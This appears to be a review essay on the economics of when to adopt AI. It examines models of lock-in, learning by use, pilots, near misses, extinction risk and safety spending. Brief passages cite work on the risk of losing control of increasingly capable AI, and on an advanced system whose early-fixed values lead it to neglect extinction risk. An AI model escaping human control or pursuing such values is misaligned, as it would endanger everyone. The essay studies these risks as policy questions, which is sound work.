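Acemoglu and Lensman note that when the size of the damage is unknown, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small. Being unable to abandon the technology would do little harm in a sector where the damage turned out to be small but great harm in one where it turned out to be large, so the first possibility does not offset the second.

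The article gives less attention to another assumption, that the new technology keeps improving at the same rate after a disaster, even though everyone now knows it is harmful. If its quality stopped improving at that point, the damage in a locked-in sector would not grow. The factor ρ − gN in the formula would become ρ, and the threshold would always rise with the growth rate. With the other values unchanged, full adoption would come near year 32 at 2.6 per cent growth and near year 19 at 3.8 per cent. The result that faster growth can call for slower adoption therefore requires society to be unable, or unwilling, to stop developing a technology it has found to be dangerous. That may be realistic if half the economy still depends on the technology and developers keep earning money from improvements, but it is a claim about politics and business that needs separate justification.

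### Do the harms of AI grow with its capability?

Acemoglu and Lensman defend proportional damage by noting that many experts worry about AI being misused or threatening human survival, and that both would be worse with a more capable system. Cyberattacks fit this well, because a system that is better at finding weaknesses in software can break into more of it. Their example of language models in schools fits less well, because a pupil who relies on a chatbot may fail to learn to write but cannot lose more than that whole skill, however good later chatbots become.

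Proportional damage also becomes extreme when it continues for decades. If a disaster struck just after full adoption in the 2.6 per cent case, half the sectors could not return to the old technology, and each would do damage averaging three times its output. Total damage would then exceed the output of the entire economy by about 70 per cent, and the excess would keep growing. Such numbers make sense only for harms that people consider worse than losing all production, such as deaths or the loss of political freedom.

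Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, took a more moderate view of the danger. He argued that the harms under discussion, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, resemble those people feared from information technology and the internet. In his model, total damage depends on how widely society adopts AI, but the damage and benefit per unit of adoption are fixed. Because AI's capability does not grow in the model, it cannot produce the result that faster growth calls for slower adoption. His main objection concerns how society learns about harm.

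Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a dangerous technology does more harm at higher levels. They also extend the central model, which leaves out mitigation, to let people reduce the harm, for example through new laws or safety research. In this extension, a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, but it is no more likely to do so at a larger scale, and may be less likely. Mitigation would make lock-in less harmful, because the damage would not last forever. But if advanced systems are harder to make safe, rapid growth could still be a reason to wait.

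In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, growth affects only the size of the damage from a disaster, but it could also affect how likely a disaster is. Tyler Cowen welcomed the paper in a July 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, but wrote that a key task was to explain the risk of serious harm instead of taking it as given. He added that a central regulator might increase the risk, for instance by pushing development into open-source projects that are harder to monitor. If so, the likelihood of a disaster would depend partly on the policy meant to guard against it.

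Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one such link for AI development. In the model, the danger of losing control of AI rises with its capability. Operating a powerful system carries a risk that builds up every month. Advancing to a stronger system carries a separate risk that depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slower progress towards the same capability therefore adds months of the first risk without reducing the second, and it makes people safer only if they use the time to learn how to control the technology.

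In Gan's numerical scenario, that learning can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent. The lower figure requires a policy that puts safety research first and then follows the same development path up to a year late, and it requires that research to be productive enough. Both figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Still, they suggest a reason for caution about fast progress that does not depend on ever-growing damage in locked-in sectors.

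Rapid change may itself cause harm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines the possibility that AI systems speed up their own development. It suggests that laws and regulators might fall behind, and that workers might suffer more when the structure of the economy changes quickly, as some economists argue they did when Chinese imports to the United States rose sharply. These harms depend on how fast capability rises, so they could occur even if the technology were safe at every level of capability once people had adjusted to it.

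### Growth above the discount rate

The largest growth rates in the debate about AI fall outside the range the model covers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its previous maximum. It gives about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of this century, but warns against placing much confidence in that estimate. Growth of 30 per cent a year is more than seven times the discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration.

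Economists disagree about how likely this is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys models whose predictions range from modest productivity gains to explosive growth, including recent work showing that automating AI research would produce an explosion only under demanding conditions.

The limit result applies only to growth rates just below the discount rate, so it does not imply that society should never adopt an explosively growing technology. When growth exceeds the discount rate, the discounted value of the technology's output is infinite. The loss from lock-in is also infinite wherever damage exceeds output, so the formula for L no longer applies. Both amounts would be finite if rapid growth later slowed down, but the model assumes constant growth rates.

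The exclusion also depends on valuing each extra unit of output equally, however rich society becomes. If extra output matters less to richer people, welfare can remain finite even when growth exceeds the discount rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses this approach to weigh the risks of AI that raises growth to between 5 and 40 per cent a year, with discount rates no higher than 5 per cent.

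## What society learns by waiting and what it learns by use

The adoption dates calculated so far assume that society's estimate of the disaster risk falls at the same pace however many sectors use the technology. At 2.6 per cent growth, more than half of that fall happens before any sector is due to adopt. If society can learn about the risk only by using the technology, it learns nothing during those years of waiting, and the best policy can shift from delay to early adoption.

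### Why no news is good news

Suppose the belief is μ and a short time dt passes. The chance that the technology is harmful and causes no disaster in that time is μ(1 − λdt). The chance of no disaster for any reason is 1 − μλdt. Bayes' rule divides one by the other to give the new belief, and subtracting the old belief leaves a change of −λμ(1 − μ)dt, or

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

This is the belief equation in Acemoglu and Lensman. It is easier to solve in odds, meaning the chance that the technology is harmful divided by the chance that it is not. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds by exp(−λ), which is 0.951 when λ is 0.05. If the odds start at 0.25 (a belief of 20 per cent), they fall to 0.152 after ten such years and 0.056 after thirty. These odds correspond to the beliefs of 13 and 5 per cent used earlier.

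A period without a disaster must be reassuring because a disaster would be alarming. Over the first ten years, there is a 7.9 per cent chance of a disaster, which would raise society's belief to 100 per cent, and a 92.1 per cent chance of none, which would lower it to 13.2 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these two beliefs average 20 per cent, which is where it started. If the average were different, society could predict which way its belief would move on average and should already have adjusted it.

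A decade without a disaster is more reassuring if a harmful technology would probably have caused one by then. Suppose half of all harmful technologies cause a disaster after ten years on average and the other half after a hundred. Thirty years without a disaster then lower the probability that the technology is harmful from 20 per cent to only 9, and almost all the remaining danger comes from the slow kind.

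Society can reasonably lower its estimate of a technology's risk without using it if evidence comes from elsewhere, such as laboratory tests, criminal misuse or small trials. Without such a source, a technology that nobody uses would cause no disasters whether or not it was harmful, so their absence would not be evidence of safety.

A simple alternative is to multiply λ in the belief equation by the share of the economy using the technology. If no one uses the technology, the belief stays at 20 per cent. If a tenth of the economy uses it, the belief falls to 17.7 per cent after thirty years without a disaster, compared with 5.3 per cent if the whole economy uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption may help society learn about misuse in general, or help a sector learn to use the technology safely. They leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

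### Gans's model of learning by use

In a 2025 paper in *Economic Policy*, Gans builds his model around this alternative. The model has two periods, and in each a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially assigns probability μ to AI being harmful and discounts second-period payoffs by a factor β.

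Harm can go unnoticed in the first period. Under learning by use, which Gans calls learning by doing, the regulator notices it with a probability equal to x, the share of the economy using AI. If the regulator notices nothing, the belief becomes

μ(1 − x)/[μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Under learning by use, if the regulator finds no harm in the first period, its estimate of the probability that AI is harmful falls from 20 per cent to zero if everyone used AI, to 11 per cent if half the economy did, and to 18 per cent if a tenth did. Under learning by waiting, or "lab learning", the regulator detects harmful AI with a fixed probability s whatever the level of use. In both cases, the regulator never mistakes harmless AI for harmful AI.

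Suppose first that society can abandon AI after the first period. Under learning by use, full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second it is worth β(1 − μ)b, because society keeps AI if it has proved harmless and drops it otherwise. The total is positive if

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if μ were below b/d. If b is 1, d is 5 and β is 0.9, the prospect of learning raises the highest μ at which the planner would adopt from 20 to 32 per cent. When μ is 30 per cent, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so adopting is worthwhile.

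Adopting in half the economy would be worse than adopting everywhere or not adopting at all. It would lower the plan's value by 0.25 in the first period, yet half of all harmful systems would go unnoticed. Expanding after finding no harm would therefore still be risky, and would add only 0.09 to the plan's value.

If society learns by waiting and can abandon the technology later, using it in the first period doesn't affect what the planner later knows or can do. The planner therefore adopts if the benefit exceeds the expected damage and otherwise waits, just as if no learning were possible. The argument for delay thus depends on lock-in as well as learning by waiting.

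Now suppose that any part of the economy that adopts AI must keep it. Under learning by use, the value of information is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the chance of noticing harm and 1 − x is the share of the economy that can still stay out. With no use there is nothing to notice, and with full use nobody is left to benefit from the warning. If some use is worthwhile, the best share is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/[2βμ(d − b)]

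up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the best share of the economy to use AI in the first period, with the values above and a laboratory that finds harm half the time.

| Belief μ | No learning | By use, can abandon | By use, locked in | By waiting, can abandon | By waiting, locked in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 0% |
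| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay belongs in the last column. Gans's conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption is strongest when society can abandon AI. With lock-in, learning by use makes an optimist more cautious and a moderate pessimist more willing to adopt. For example, a planner with a belief of 17 per cent should keep AI out of 38 per cent of the economy instead of adopting everywhere, and one with a belief of 22 per cent should adopt in 44 per cent instead of nowhere.

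These figures are recalculated from the payoffs because Gans's January 2024 manuscript contains errors. Its cut-off for AI that society can abandon has a minus sign in the denominator where the proof gives a plus. With lock-in, the manuscript's limit would allow some use up to a belief of 27 per cent. But at that belief, a first period without disaster only just makes expansion worthwhile, so expansion brings no gain to offset the first period's losses. Counting those losses lowers the limit to 23 per cent. The table's qualitative pattern still matches Gans's description.

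Preparing to limit harm also reduces the value of learning about it. If society believes the chance of harm is 15 per cent and can abandon AI, learning from full use is worth 0.54. Cutting the damage from 5 to 3, for example by building tools against misinformation, halves that value because there is less harm to avoid. Gans therefore treats mitigation and learning by use as substitutes. Mitigation still makes adoption more attractive overall, since the expected gain in the first period rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

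### Which harms need real use to find?

Laboratory evidence is most useful when a technology works the same way outside the laboratory. Gans gives the examples of drugs, building codes and the safety of physical products. The evidence is less useful when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, and it can then be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A short trial of generative AI in schools might find that pupils lose motivation but miss the benefits of personal tuition over several years. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but alter behaviour once everyone uses it.

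*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. It argues that the case for a pause depends on what can be learned during it. That is a fair test of any proposed delay, but it doesn't settle whether to delay AI as a whole, because some harms are easier to study before release than others. Researchers can test whether a system will help with a cyberattack before it is released, but such a test can't show how a labour market will adjust.

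The most important limit on Gans's argument is that society must be able to suffer the harm and still act on what it has learned. In his model, early discovery is valuable because it lets society avoid damage in the second period. If the first period's damage is permanent and complete, as in human extinction, there is no later damage left to avoid. Making adoption reversible would not help either, because withdrawing the technology would not undo the harm. Gans directs his argument at milder harms.

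Even for smaller harms, Gans assumes that the regulator recognises harm correctly and can act one period later. His model also has a single planner, though he notes that countries could learn from one another's adoption, which would leave each with too little incentive to experiment. He excludes the danger that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because it is unclear that any learning process could guide policy on it. A regulator might recognise that harm but no longer have the power to reverse it.

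### A pilot in a tenth of the economy

The two-period example from the start can include a trial. The technology yields 10 a period if the whole economy uses it, and with probability 0.2 it causes damage of 70 in the second period. Adopters cannot withdraw. Suppose a tenth of the economy adopts first, and this is enough to reveal whether the technology will cause the damage.

The pilot yields 1 in the first period. If the technology is harmless, everyone uses it in the second period, which yields 10. If it is harmful, only the pilot sectors are stuck with it, and they produce 1 and cause damage of 7, for a net loss of 6. The expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8.

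| Plan | If time alone reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait one period | 8 | 0 |
| Pilot in a tenth of the economy | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Adopt everywhere at once | 6 | 6 |

If time alone reveals the truth, the pilot is slightly worse than waiting, because it exposes a tenth of the economy to the risk and yields no extra information. If only use reveals it, a society that waits learns nothing and never adopts. When society does not know which kind of learning applies, waiting is better than the pilot only if society is at least 97.5 per cent sure that time alone will reveal the truth.

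This makes a strong case for pilots, but the case depends on the pilot being conclusive. Suppose society learns only from use, and the pilot exposes a harmful technology with probability r. A clean result justifies expansion only if r is above one third, and the pilot beats adopting everywhere at once only if r is above five sixths. If r equalled the share of the economy taking part, as in Gans's model, a pilot in a tenth of the economy would be worth 0.6. The best plan would then be to start with about 92 per cent of the economy, which would be worth 6.1, because only large-scale use would be likely to reveal the harm.

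Pilots work best for testing harms that appear at small scale. A pilot in a few schools may be enough to find out whether chatbots prevent pupils from learning to write. But a small pilot can't show what happens to an election when every campaign can produce unlimited false material, because that harm depends on how many people use the technology at once.

### When the prospect of better science justifies caution

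Under the Precautionary Principle, as stated in the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether expecting to know more later is a reason to act sooner. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic, and the later damage depends on their total consumption. Society learns by waiting in this model, because research produces its findings however much people consume.

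One analysis compares two societies that face the same initial risk, only one of which expects useful findings before it chooses its later consumption. That society can adapt to what it learns, which is a reason to postpone sacrifices. But it will also consume more later if the findings are reassuring, so it expects to carry more risk, which is a reason to consume less now and keep something in reserve.

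Which effect is larger depends on people's risk aversion and prudence. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. Prudence measures how strongly people want to save more when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

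Economists often describe preferences with a single number, γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At consumption c, absolute risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. The two effects cancel when γ equals 1, and when γ is above 1, expecting better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good today.

Gollier and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate effect, which gives society a reason to keep options open. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society is risk-neutral, so the trade-off between prudence and risk aversion does not arise, and their case for delay rests on lock-in. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, later used a general framework to bring option value and precaution closer together. In their work, whether uncertainty calls for caution depends on the conditions.

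### Experiments that risk a breakdown

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, studied learning by use directly. Several users choose between a safe machine with a known cost and a risky one that is cheaper if it is good but breaks down more often if it is bad. Everyone sees everyone else's breakdowns. While none occurs, the belief that the risky machine is bad follows the equation above, except that the speed is proportional to total use of that machine, so the belief doesn't change if nobody uses it.

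In the simplest case, a good machine never breaks down, so one breakdown is proof that the machine is bad and everyone returns to the safe one. Let c be the yearly cost of the safe machine, h the cost of a breakdown, r the discount rate and λ the yearly breakdown rate of a bad machine. If N users cooperate, they should try the risky machine as long as the belief is below

(r + Nλ)c/[(rh + Nc)λ]

Suppose c is 1, h is 100, r is 4 per cent and λ is 0.05. A user who considered only current costs would try the machine at beliefs up to 20 per cent. A user who planned ahead would try it at beliefs up to 36 per cent, because they could return to the safe machine after a breakdown. Ten cooperating users should try it at beliefs up to 77 per cent, because a single breakdown would inform all ten.

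Refusing to experiment has more lasting consequences here than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because a society whose belief is above the cut-off never tries the machine and so never learns anything that would change its belief. A mistaken fear can last forever unless something else changes, such as the cost of the safe alternative.

The motivating example is the lithium-ion battery in passenger aircraft. After these batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliners, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. Airbus could learn from Boeing's trouble and switch to an alternative it knew well. Few users of a general-purpose technology would be able to switch so easily.

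Independent users experiment too little because they can learn from others' experiments without running their own. Keller and Rady found that in the equilibrium where all users behave alike, users deciding whether to start experimenting tolerate more pessimism about the technology than a lone user would, but less than a cooperating group should. With the numbers above, their limit lies between 36 and 77 per cent. So when society learns only by use, firms can be too slow to try a new technology.

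In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) propose that a regulator who collects evidence from early users should publish bad news at once but delay good news. Users then gain less by waiting for others to go first, and they still hear promptly about failures. Knoepfle and Salmi link this result to rules that require firms to report fatal breakdowns quickly.

### Harm that follows its cause after a delay

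A pilot is less informative if harm takes years to appear. With an average delay of twenty years, a five-year pilot would expose only 22 per cent of harmful technologies. In the example above, finding no harm in the pilot would then be too little evidence to justify expansion.

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, built a general model of this problem. Society controls a quantity, such as the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, but society does not notice the trigger, and the catastrophe happens only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, where the skater may still turn back after the first crack, and the damage depends on how far from shore the skater is when the ice breaks.

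They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred. Suppose a large expansion of a technology has a 20 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe, with an average delay of twenty years. The legacy falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a catastrophe and to 5 per cent after thirty. These are the same numbers as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but here the years without a catastrophe are informative because society has already taken the risk.

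Further expansion raises the legacy again. If society takes another step after ten years, and that step has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe that the first did not, the legacy rises from 13 to 22 per cent. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety when most of the use is recent. If a technology has been available for ten years but spread mainly in the last two, its slow harms have had little time to appear.

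The best response depends on how much pulling back would reduce the damage. If it would do little, a higher legacy is a reason to expand use, because society might as well enjoy benefits that may soon end anyway. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If pulling back would greatly reduce the damage, society should cut back early, wait while the legacy falls, and then expand again, eventually reaching or passing the level at which it began cutting back.

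Liski and Salanié apply their results to pandemics and climate change. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, pulling back before a disaster would limit the damage because fewer sectors would be at risk of lock-in. If a trigger preceded the disaster in that economy, the case for restricting use early and then expanding it again would seem to fit more closely. How long the restriction should last would depend on how long the harm takes to appear, which society may not know.

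### Near misses

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society observes either a disaster or nothing. Real technologies also produce warnings, such as a near miss or a small case of a feared misuse. In the more general version of Keller and Rady's model, good machines also break down occasionally, so a breakdown makes it more likely that a machine is bad but doesn't prove it. A warning that is n times as likely if a technology is harmful as if it is not multiplies the odds that the technology is harmful by n.

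Suppose the belief that the technology is harmful has fallen to 14 per cent, as it does between eight and nine years into the published calibration. A warning then occurs that is five times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is not. The odds rise from 0.163 to 0.814, so the belief rises to 45 per cent. If society then learned only from the absence of a disaster, the belief would take 32 years to return to 14 per cent.

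A late warning could reverse most or all adoption. In year 30 of the calibration with 2.6 per cent growth, the belief is 5.3 per cent and 29 per cent of sectors should be using the technology. The same warning would raise the belief to 22 per cent and push the damage threshold, L, below 1, so every sector should go back to the old technology. Adoption would then take about 21 years to return to 29 per cent. In year 40, the warning would cut the best level of adoption from 78 per cent to 7 per cent.

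In Acemoglu and Lensman's benchmark, no such reversal can occur before a disaster, because until then the belief only falls. If a warning raised the belief, their adoption condition would still apply at the new level, as long as warnings arrive whether or not anyone uses the technology and sectors can still switch back freely. If switching back were costly, planners who knew a warning might come would have another reason to adopt slowly from the start.

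A period without disaster is also more reassuring when warnings could have occurred and did not. Suppose a harmful technology produces a warning every ten years on average, and a harmless technology produces one every fifty. Ten years with neither a warning nor a disaster would lower the probability that the technology is harmful from 20 to 6 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if we considered only the absence of disaster. A regulator gets this benefit only if firms report near misses, because an absence of reports is much weaker evidence when firms can hide them.

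How much a warning should change the belief depends on how much more likely the warning is if the technology is harmful than if it is harmless. If it were only twice as likely, the belief would rise from 14 to 25 per cent instead of 45. If it were equally likely either way, the belief would not change, however frightening the event. Counting AI incidents is therefore not enough, because their number will rise with use even if the technology is harmless. A regulator needs to know whether incidents are more frequent per unit of use than they would be if the technology were safe.

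## Disasters that threaten lives: risk aversion and spending on safety

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is risk-neutral, so extra output in one sector can make up for an equal amount of damage in another. This is reasonable if a disaster disrupts production, but not if it kills everyone, since nobody would be left to enjoy the extra output.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the effect of wealth on willingness to prevent a disaster also depends on the kind of disaster. A rich society and a poor one would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid a disaster that would destroy a tenth of everyone's consumption. If the disaster would end human life, the rich society would usually give up a larger share, because it values extra consumption less and each year of life more.

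### How long to use a technology that might kill everyone

Jones derived a rule for the second case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in *AER: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability h of human extinction. After T years of use, consumption per person is exp(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−hT). Society then stops using AI and keeps the higher consumption forever. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so T measures how intensively society uses AI.

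Let u(c) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consumption c, with death counted as zero. Society chooses T to make exp(−hT) × u(c) as large as possible. One more year of use brings a chance h of losing u(c). It also adds gc to consumption, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c). Society should stop when the expected loss, h × u(c), equals the gain, u′(c) × gc. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives

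h × v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets v at 6. Population size and the discount rate don't appear in the rule because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

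If AI raises growth to 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, society should use it until v(c), the value of a year of life, rises from 6 to 10 times annual consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and v(c) = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Consumption must then rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and humanity has a 67 per cent chance of surviving that long. When γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, so consumption needs to rise by only 57 per cent, which takes about four and a half years.

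The table gives the best length of use and the total chance of extinction. The rows for 1 and 2 per cent match Jones's results, and the other two come from the same formula.

| Yearly extinction risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% | 5.7 years, 3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1% | 0.5 years, 1% |
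| 2% | Never use | Never use | Never use |

If the yearly risk is above 10/6 per cent (about 1.7 per cent), society should never use the technology, whatever the value of γ, because the expected loss of life in the first year of use would outweigh the growth gained that year.

Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the years in the table are not forecasts. The case for long use under logarithmic utility is also weaker than it appears from the table. Forty years of use at a yearly risk of 1 per cent raises expected utility from 6 to 6.70. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, achieving more than three quarters of the gain, and would lower the chance of extinction from 33 per cent to 18 per cent.

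People with different incomes would also disagree about the gamble. When γ is 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would start using AI at any yearly risk below 4 per cent. For someone with twice the average, the limit is about 0.8 per cent.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ at 2, today's utility is 6 and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. So even a technology that made everyone infinitely rich would justify only a small risk to their lives.

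Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk in a second model, where society faces the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. Future well-being is discounted at 2 per cent a year, half of which reflects an annual death rate of 1 per cent. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and total discounted well-being is 325. With AI, growth of 10 per cent raises the total to 341.7, so adoption is worthwhile if the chance of survival is at least 325/341.7, which means a risk of at most 4.9 per cent. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

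AI might also help people live longer. If it halved the yearly death rate to 0.5 per cent, total well-being at 10 per cent growth would rise to 458 and the acceptable extinction risk to 29 per cent. The gain is large because longer lives add more years of well-being, whereas extra consumption can only raise each year's well-being closer to its limit.

Caring more about the distant future makes this difference even larger. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 per cent if AI does nothing for mortality, but rises to 91 per cent if it halves the death rate. With a constant birth rate, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever, but a high acceptable risk does not depend on this growth. Jones shows that a society with a fixed number of births each year would still accept a risk of up to 50 per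 cent to double everyone's lifespan, if it did not discount the future and added up everyone's well-being.

These figures treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, because extinction also ends everything that might have come later. They would set lower limits.

The same valuation of life implies that society should spend heavily on safety if the spending works. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head, or $5,000 a year if spread over twenty years. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

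### When faster growth can lower total risk

In Jones's model, society is safe once it stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the world already contains dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so society remains in danger even if it stops. They call the danger from having a technology "state risk" and the danger from developing one "transition risk."

In the first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose one stage of technology carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 61 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. A society that stopped advancing partway through the stage would face the same risk every year until disaster struck.

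Faster progress helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argue that safety should improve because people will pay more for it as they get richer.

In their second model, technology would allow consumption of A, which grows at a rate g. Society consumes a share x and gives up the rest for safety, for example through restrictions on dangerous production or spending on pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

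h = k × A^a × x^b

where k, a and b are constants. Risk rises with technology but falls as society gives up more consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is larger than a, so a society that holds its consumption constant and puts all further growth into safety can reduce the risk.

A poor society should spend nothing on safety, because extra consumption is worth a great deal to it and the future it might lose is worth comparatively little. The risk therefore rises with technology at first. As the society grows richer, extra consumption becomes worth less to it and its future worth more, so it gives up an increasing share of its consumption for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

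Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ. Under the best policy, the utility gained from a 1 per cent rise in consumption must equal the expected loss from the extra danger that comes with it. When γ is above 1, that gain shrinks towards zero as society gets richer, while the value of the future levels off. The yearly risk must therefore shrink too, and in the long run it falls each year by

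g × (b − a)(γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1)

This is fast enough to keep the total risk finite, so humanity may survive indefinitely. When γ is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the total risk grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually happens.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows at 2 per cent, γ is 1.5, a is 1 and b is 2. The yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. By the formula, the yearly risk falls by only 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, so more than nine tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. Consumption eventually grows at 0.8 per cent instead of 2, because society has to spend an ever larger share of its potential income on safety.

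In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about the same amount. This is a reason against delay, but not a strong one. If a ten-year pause also reduced a separate AI risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, that reduction would outweigh the extra exposure to other risks.

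### Objections to buying safety through growth

The results apply when all technology speeds up together. The conclusion can reverse if society speeds up only the dangerous technologies while safety measures improve no faster than they otherwise would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is proportional to the level of dangerous technology divided by the square of elapsed time. Humanity may survive if that level grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but a catastrophe is certain if it grows faster.

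The effect of acceleration on total transition risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Doubling the speed of development halves the time spent in danger, so the total stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, but it doubles if the yearly risk quadruples. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy makes acceleration more likely to lower the total, provided that society is already spending on safety. This result relies partly on a single safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Wastewater testing for new diseases works this way, whereas every laboratory must buy its own protective equipment.

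*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate can still be lower than the current one, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in inferring that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their earlier results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

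A more serious objection is that the model assumes a single planner sets policy, weighing consumption against everyone's survival. Carl Shulman argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, that countries may build dangerous technology, however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. Wealth would not make them safer unless they could also agree on restraint. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the danger depends on market structure and institutions, which affect how developers divide their resources between speed and safety.

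*The Economics of p(doom)* describes a problem specific to AI. An advanced system that makes the decisions may do too little to reduce the risk of extinction, however rich the economy becomes, if people fixed its values before anyone understood that growth raises that risk.

Aschenbrenner also warned in his original draft that even good policy may be unable to prevent a catastrophe if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

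Participants in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another online discussion, raised the case of a society that faces little danger now but a very high peak in danger later, perhaps from AI. That is a reason to go slowly only if society can use the time before the peak to lower it.

### Using a delay to reduce the danger

Jones mentions in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. He derives his limits on acceptable risk from a choice between adopting now and never adopting, and they can be far too high when waiting is possible.

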